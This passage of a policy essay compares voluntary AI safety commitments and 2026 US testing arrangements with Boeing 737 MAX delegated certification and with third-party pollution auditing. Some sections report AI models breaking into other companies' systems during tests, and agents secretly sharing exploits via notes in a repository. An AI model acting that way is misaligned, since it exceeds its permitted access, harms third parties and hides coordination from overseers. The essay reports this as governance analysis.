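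Some developers have also supported legislation, as Anthropic did in California. At the federal level, legislation may not have been an option. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. A voluntary arrangement may therefore reflect the government's preference as much as the companies'.

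### The commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and public trust. In the fact sheet announcing them, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House also said it would develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation, so the companies signed under some threat of a mandate. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

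Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in the companies' own public documents. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

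The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the companies that joined in September 2023.

Companies did well on promises that cost them little or helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing centre. But only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. For the security of model weights, the average score was about 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but only 17%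 fits the company scores they report.)

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might protect its weights well but say little about how, for security reasons. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores don't show what the commitments changed, because a company got the same credit for something it would have done anyway.

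For these reasons, the 53% average doesn't mean that companies kept about half their commitments. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so only the companies knew how many they had kept.

### Government testing and the June 2026 order

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of powerful models to run safety tests and share the results with the government. The voluntary commitments remained, and officials continued to seek access to models by agreement. In May 2026 the administration announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess their models before release.

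Officials gained a new reason to want that access in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and restricted it to a small group of partners. The administration drafted an order on testing such models, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May in front of technology executives. He cancelled the event, saying that the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

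Accounts differ on how much the order changed before Trump signed it. PPC Land reports that the May draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and that Trump delayed signing after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, calls it a scaled-back version of the draft. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as "nearly identical" to the draft that Politico published on 22 May, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) agrees. These accounts are compatible, because cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 changes only one number in the text.

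If industry's objections caused that cut, they removed two thirds of the government's review time. Private knowledge could matter a great deal in setting the length of a review, because a developer knows how much another month's delay would hurt it and officials don't. But the reason Trump gave in public was competition with China, which he could have worried about without any confidential information from a developer. Sacks' objections may have persuaded him because of their long relationship. The episode is better evidence of industry influence in general than of influence through private knowledge.

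The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers", so the companies being tested help write the rules for the tests. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that will get it early. The 30 days in the text come before release to those partners, which may happen before public release, the point that news reports often use instead.

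Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part. The order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone, so a model wouldn't qualify just for being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The order also rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day it discussed the framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that there was no plan to make the details public.

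Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who spoke to journalists. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a source familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were almost ready for launch, not early versions. That would make the tests more realistic but leave less time to fix any problems. The company's employees would have limited access to the model during the review. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which regulators otherwise see very little of.

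The order also allows the government to keep its threshold secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Classifying some of this is reasonable, since a published cyber benchmark could show hostile states what American officials look for. But the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers may learn how the government judges their models while the public does not.

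This creates a second information gap, between the government and the public. The second gap may help close the first, because a developer is likely to share more information if it trusts officials to keep it confidential. But it also makes officials harder to check. An agency like the one in Laffont and Tirole's model can more easily pretend to have found nothing when outsiders don't know what it was supposed to look for.

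Both gaps disadvantage smaller developers. They were not part of the discussions, and companies that release open-weight models are unsure whether they can submit them or what would happen if they did. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, warning that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". Their letter was released by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), and the signatories included both Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute. However, the letter gives no example of a company using the framework to disadvantage a rival.

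Secrecy can also hurt the large developers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models. A federal court later blocked the designation. A company with that history may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. In the example, if the developer would lose 15 in government business by refusing, it would accept a burden of up to 45 instead of 30.

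### The September accord

By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

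Under the accord, the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, give staff the power to monitor them, use independent auditors, and have an independent board committee review progress. They also said they would work to stop their tools from hacking or accessing "technical systems in unintended ways", according to the copy Trump posted, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

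The models of pre-emption fit this sequence fairly well. The break-ins made regulation more likely, so the companies had more reason to promise something. But a federal mandate was still unlikely while the president opposed it, which would explain why the companies promised so little. Public opinion may have mattered just as much. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and an election was five weeks away.

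Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, the accord's first deadline. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor that a company chooses and pays may also hesitate to criticise it.

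The deadlines make the promises easier to check than those of 2023, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. Finding out whether Meta's internal standards are any good would be much harder, because each company sets its own. (The same month, several developers also signed ten broad principles in Britain, as LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports.)

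### Are the models too complex for outsiders?

After signing the accord, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and gave the difficulty of examining AI models as a reason to leave that job to the companies that make them. He told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to "get into these models", adding, "They're very complex."

The argument fits badly with the accord, since an independent auditor also needs access to the models. The NSA needs access too, under Trump's own June order. Britain's AI Security Institute had already gained access and published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks the day before Trump spoke.

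Complexity is a problem for developers too. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced July's break-in at Hugging Face back to early May. Agents struggling with their tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and they eventually used it to share partial exploits and divide the work. Meta's incident began when an outside testing company misconfigured an evaluation. If models are so complex that outsiders can't check them reliably, there is little reason to assume insiders can. The same complexity could justify making developers prove that a model is safe before they use it.

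Some of the most useful evidence isn't technical. Duball notes that The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. The newspaper had seen company emails. An official with the power to demand those emails could see that staff were worried without understanding how a neural network works.

Trump was right that outsiders find some things hard to examine, such as how a company uses its models internally. But this is mainly because they lack access, which a law could give them. Expertise also costs money, and the American testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

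His remark is weak evidence that the information gap produced the policy. He had opposed AI regulation for other reasons, including competition with China, and he had political ties to the industry. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. He may have used complexity to justify a decision he would have made anyway.

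### The independence of the federal testing centre

If companies police themselves, a government laboratory that can contradict them becomes more important. The American laboratory, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

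ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, cites two former officials who said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

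Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But when a centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problems, found some and kept quiet, or did very little testing.

At least one developer, OpenAI, has asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support. A developer might want this because it takes the risks seriously, or because approval from a respected centre would help it sell its models. It might also prefer a federal tester it can work with to a series of state laws. If any of these motives is at work, developers don't always gain from the government's ignorance.

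### The case for voluntary arrangements

Supporters of voluntary arrangements argue that they are faster than legislation, and they do take less time to agree. Officials completed the testing framework about two months after the June order, whereas New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than 18 months after the legislature first passed it. But carrying out an agreement takes more time. The companies that signed the September accord gave themselves three months to hire an auditor. Seventeen months after the first companies made the 2023 commitments, most of the 16 signatories had published nothing to show that they protected their model weights.

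The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that they give governments access that no law yet requires. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US testing centre direct access to their models by the end of 2024, and three more companies agreed to pre-release assessments in May 2026. PPC Land reports that the European Commission gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and reached an agreement with Anthropic over Mythos by 1 June, two months before it could enforce the AI Act's duties on such models. Without this cooperation, officials would have had to wait for legislation or a public release.

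However, a developer can decline to renew that access, and officials may see only the models and versions that the developer chooses to submit. Access can also depend on other governments. According to people who spoke to CNBC, Anthropic told the Commission that it needed US government permission to share Mythos.

Voluntary arrangements could also let legislators see what works before they make it compulsory. This happened to some extent with safety frameworks. If California and New York had legislated in 2022, they would have had much less to copy.

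Congress has had less chance to learn from the federal arrangements. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Yet the administration had not published its testing framework, and its testing centre had stopped releasing reports. A member of Congress drafting a bill that month could read the safety frameworks that California requires large developers to publish, but not the terms on which the same companies had agreed to federal testing.

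## What does aircraft certification at Boeing show, and how far does it apply to AI?

American aircraft makers also do much of their own safety checking, but under binding rules and with authority that the government can withdraw. Under this system, called delegated certification, a regulator authorises a manufacturer's staff to check compliance on the regulator's behalf. Its best-known failure is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

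The 737 MAX crashes led to unusually thorough investigations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others. The records show what Boeing's engineers knew, what they told officials, and what those officials decided without knowing the rest. Researchers who study AI policy have no comparable records.

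### How the FAA delegates certification

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, the manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA, which approves the design. The FAA sets the safety standards, the manufacturer has to show that its design meets them, and the FAA decides whether it does. Every plane built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the plane matches the design and is safe to fly.

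US law lets the FAA delegate much of this work, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created the current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The manufacturer divides the certification work into plans, each covering part of the aircraft, and the FAA decides which to delegate. It is supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety and delegate only what is low-risk or well understood. For the delegated work, some of the manufacturer's employees, called authorised representatives, examine the evidence and approve it on the FAA's behalf. The FAA then reviews their work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and decides whether to issue the certificate.

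Boeing appointed, paid and supervised its roughly 1,500 authorised representatives. Under the previous system, the FAA appointed individual engineers itself. Many of them also worked for manufacturers, but they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

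The FAA adopted ODA because it had few staff, aircraft were becoming more complex, and the people who understood a new design best worked for the company that had designed it. Boeing filtered its representatives' questions, which was meant to save the FAA's specialists time. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, or one for every 60 or so authorised representatives. Only six of the engineers were senior. The engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing. The FAA kept less of this work as the MAX programme went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

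### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX was an updated version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. It had larger engines in a different position, which tended to make the nose rise in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

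MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push it down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS could push the nose down again.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely perform, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. It had previously built a safer version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

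On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157.

### What Boeing knew and whom it told

Boeing had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous six years before the first crash. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA,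 and Boeing said it had not been required to.

Boeing also had a large financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

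At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as "a new function" might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. An authorised representative, who was supposed to act for the FAA, agreed. Boeing later told the committee in a letter that the employees had decided to keep the name MCAS, but it left out their decision about how to describe the system to outsiders. The company did give the FAA some documents that described MCAS as new.

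Several Boeing employees noticed the problems that later caused the crashes. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS activated repeatedly on a test flight and the pilot had trouble controlling the plane's trim, an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing reviewed the repeated activations, decided that they didn't violate any requirement and made minor adjustments. Nobody passed these concerns to the FAA.

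Important facts about MCAS didn't reach everyone at Boeing either. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. He told the committee that he hadn't known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. Economic models of regulation usually treat a company as a single party that knows its own facts, but at Boeing different employees knew different facts.

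The FAA received some of the information, but it did not reach every office that needed it. Boeing said it told the agency about the expanded MCAS many times, and FAA staff saw it operate on certification flights. But the official who decided whether the pilots' manual would mention MCAS worked in a different office, the Aircraft Evaluation Group. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked her office for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. The office agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner himself knew.

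The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reached similar conclusions in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents as MCAS changed, and that the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the system. The board therefore couldn't properly assess what training pilots needed.

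Most pilots learned that MCAS existed only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing sent airlines a description of it on 10 November 2018. The company had also failed to tell them about a broken alert. In August 2017 it discovered that the alert, meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of MAX planes. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing kept delivering the planes and gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

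An official made the decision about the manual without a fact that the company had, and the decision suited the company. Studies of AI lobbying have not found evidence of a specific decision like this. However, the Boeing decision concerned how the FAA applied its rules to one aircraft, not what the rules said.

Another decision was closer to the bargaining over costs that people worry about with AI. Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the MAX from a requirement for a modern system that helps pilots deal with several warnings at once, arguing that installing it would be impractical and expensive. The FAA accepted this argument. The House committee thinks the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. But this doesn't show that Boeing exaggerated the cost, and even if it did, an honest estimate might have led to the same exemption.

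### Concealment, delegation or weak capacity?

Concealment best explains the decisions about pilot training. If Boeing had told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS was now much more powerful, the group would have had a reason to keep it in the manual. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

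But much of what the FAA didn't know had not been illegally concealed. No rule required Boeing to report the 10-second test, and an engineer who wrongly believed that MCAS would shut down had nothing to hide. A penalty for lying would not have alerted the FAA to the test or the mistake, but a duty to report unfavourable test results and staff concerns might have.

Delegation itself is harder to blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate, and concludes that even extensive delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged and supervises it properly. Ending delegation would not necessarily have brought the engineers' warnings to the FAA, because the engineers would still have worked for Boeing, but without any duty to represent the FAA.

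The way Boeing ran its delegated work did make those warnings less likely to get out. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of responding authorised representatives perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme knew about the survey but told the committee that they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The survey doesn't show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS, and representatives who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. But the FAA already had grounds for concern. In a 2015 settlement, it had made Boeing agree that the two people in charge of its ODA unit would not advocate for the company.

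A shortage of experienced staff probably explains most of what the FAA missed about the design. The agency had the legal power to ask for any document it needed and had already received some of the relevant information, but it had too few people who could put that information together. The technical review found that the FAA had only two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new engineers, and very few specialists in how people interact with machines.

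The FAA's handling of the safety assessments fits this explanation, because the agency gave up its last detailed look at MCAS without any Boeing employee having to hide anything. It had originally kept the right to approve the two assessments that covered the system. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because it needed corrections, and in the same response delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the plane two months later.

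Two further sources support this. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined the FAA's certification of the MAX and its supervision of Boeing's delegated work, and concluded that the agency had not fully understood MCAS (Shepardson, 2021). In an internal FAA survey from the winter of 2019–20, one employee compared facing Boeing in meetings to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, so the survey may overstate how common such views were.

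More staff would not have solved every problem, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the experts they had. The agency's specialists objected to how Boeing protected the MAX's rudder cables and to a change in the 787's lightning protection, but their managers sided with Boeing both times. The House committee describes the FAA's weak oversight as the result of regulatory capture. In these two cases the specialists understood the problem, so Boeing's influence did not depend on the agency's ignorance.

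The three causes also made one another worse. The FAA had few engineers, so it delegated more, and as a result fewer of its engineers saw the documents that might have led them to question Boeing's description of MCAS. We therefore can't divide the blame exactly among the causes. The House committee also investigated only Boeing's ODA unit, so it couldn't compare Boeing with a manufacturer that had the same delegated powers but a better record.

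### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its conditions through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each new authorised representative individually, and the Act makes it illegal for a supervisor at a large manufacturer to interfere with their work. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical decisions. Under these rules, Boeing would have found it much harder to defend its silence about the 10-second test.

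Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports the inspector general's finding that the FAA had still not established thorough oversight of Boeing's authorised representatives and was short of engineers. The FAA agreed to carry out all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. Boeing could therefore still affect the evidence after the danger of MCAS was known.

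In February 2024 an expert panel created under the 2020 law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and furlough decisions. The law had given the representatives more protection, but they were still Boeing employees.

A month earlier, a panel covering an unused emergency exit had blown off a MAX operated by Alaska Airlines, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair and had not recorded doing so. The board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its workers, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

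The accident shows that a government inspector may not find what a company misses. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the FAA, not Boeing, had certified that plane. By the time it did so, an interior panel covered the place where the bolts were missing. Demanding Boeing's records would not have helped either, because the relevant record didn't exist. The FAA could have found the mistake only by watching the work or by noticing earlier that the factory often failed to keep such records.

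The FAA has since let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. It had stopped Boeing from doing so for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA inspected finished planes in alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that the two were reaching similar findings and that Boeing could again certify all its MAX and 787 planes (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The change took effect on 20 July (Corry, 2026, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*).

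Taking turns gave the FAA a direct comparison between Boeing's checks and its own. The comparison is better evidence than a promise from Boeing, but Boeing's inspectors knew the agency was comparing their work and had good reason to be careful. Similar findings could also mean both sides were missing the same faults, as they had with the bolts. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, where they would have had a better chance of seeing them.

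This authority is much narrower than ODA as a whole. It covers whether a finished plane matches an approved design. The planes that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had a dangerous design, so even perfect inspections would not have removed MCAS.

### What aviation's safety record can prove

The best defence of delegation is that flying became very safe while manufacturers did most of the checking. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines operated at least 10.5 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. Over the 20 years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95%. These figures would be very unlikely if the system routinely let manufacturers approve dangerous planes.

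The record shows that extensive delegation is compatible with a very high level of safety. It doesn't show that delegation caused the improvement or that a stricter system would have done worse. Pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and near-miss reporting also affect the number of deaths. If better training prevented ten crashes and weak certification caused one, the number of crashes would still fall.

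The American figures also leave out the two MAX crashes, because both planes belonged to foreign airlines. They provide little evidence about ODA, because the FAA did not fully introduce it until 2009, and many of the planes that American airlines flew over the next decade had designs that the agency had approved earlier. The House committee points out that regulators grounded both the 787 and the MAX, two Boeing models developed under ODA. It accepts that ODA did not cause all of their problems, and two models from one company are too few to judge the whole system.

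A good record for existing planes is also weak evidence that a new one is safe. Suppose a new design has a flaw that causes one crash in every 500,000 flights. After 100,000 flights, there would still be an 82% chance that it had never crashed. Regulators who relied on its record would probably see nothing wrong, even though the plane was several times more dangerous than the worldwide average of one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

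AI developers can't yet offer even this kind of defence. Airlines count flights and deaths, and investigators can usually find out why a plane crashed, but there is no agreed count of how often an AI model could have caused a catastrophe. A developer that has released ten models without a disaster may have good safeguards, or its models may not have been capable of causing one. In the second case, its record would be weak evidence that a more capable model is safe.

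### How far does the comparison apply to AI?

AI developers face much weaker controls than Boeing did, though critics of AI self-regulation sometimes treat Boeing as a warning of what could happen. The FAA sets standards that every airliner must meet, while California's law lets each large developer write the safety framework it must follow. An FAA engineer who learned that a Boeing pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond could have compared this with the official assumption of four seconds, but an official who learns that an AI model's safeguards failed in 8% of tests has no legal limit to compare that with.

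Binding standards did not prevent the crashes, though. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The technical review warns that as aircraft systems become more complex, complying with every rule does not guarantee safety, because the rules may not cover how systems interact. This problem would be worse for general-purpose AI models, which have far more uses than an airliner. A legislature that wrote detailed AI standards would still need officials who could recognise dangers the standards missed.

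The FAA can also refuse to issue a certificate, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Boeing couldn't have sold the MAX for passenger service without one, so it had a strong reason to provide any document the FAA insisted on. The FAA failed to make full use of this power, which AI regulators mostly lack. California and New York do not require developers to get approval before they release a model, and federal testing is voluntary. An American official who suspects that a developer is withholding a test result therefore has much less leverage than the FAA had.

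Foreign regulators also protected the public. China, the EU, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did so three days after the second crash. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the technical review as a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among the world's regulators. The European Commission can similarly restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, but Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power.

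This protection works less well for AI. An American plane that flies to Paris has to satisfy European regulators, but a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices never reaches the European market. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, no regulator can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

AI developers, like Boeing, can benefit from describing their own products to regulators. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system, which made officials less likely to examine it closely. SB 53's duty to publish a risk summary also applies to a substantially modified version of an old model, and the developer makes the first judgement about what counts as substantial. If extra training makes a model much better at hacking, the developer might call it a minor update, and officials would need their own tests to dispute this.

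Aircraft and AI models can also both change after officials have formed a view of them. MCAS became more than four times as powerful in the last year before certification, while some documents still described the old version. An AI developer could give a government laboratory one version of a model and release another after more training. AI regulators would have less time to notice the change, because the voluntary federal framework gives officials at most 30 days with a model, whereas certification of the MAX took nearly five years.

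Boeing's authorised representatives also had a formal duty to the FAA that safety staff at AI companies do not have to any regulator. California protects some of those staff as whistleblowers, but nobody has appointed them to act for the state. Introducing something like ODA for AI would therefore increase government control, not reduce it. It would require an agency with its own standards, the power to refuse approval and enough engineers to supervise the company's staff. (Proposals to use private auditors would change who does the checking, but not the need for someone to supervise it.)

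Some lessons from Boeing would be easier to apply. A legislature could require AI developers to give regulators their worst test results as well as their conclusions, and to let safety staff raise concerns with an official without going through a manager. Lawmakers could adopt both measures without first deciding how safe a model must be. With similar rules at Boeing, the FAA might have learned about the 10-second test in 2012 and the question about the single sensor in 2015, before the MAX carried any passengers.

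## Do outside auditors reduce the developers' advantage?

Officials could rely on an independent auditor to look for a developer's worst test results instead of waiting for the developer to hand them over. An auditor may be able to hire engineers more easily than a government agency can, and it can study models that only the company's employees use. But the developer may choose the auditor, pay it, decide what it examines, control what it sees and limit what it publishes. In that case, the auditor learns some of what the developer knows, but officials and the public learn only what the developer allows the auditor to pass on.

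In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI let METR use the final model and read the raw text of its reasoning. METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had changed anything in it.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

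Factories in India provide some of the best evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who hires and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution.

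The system's formal rules were strict. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800), so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

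The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of doing the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
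- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat some of those auditors' readings too. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. The auditors had also placed 73% of plants just below the limit, where the repeat checks found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

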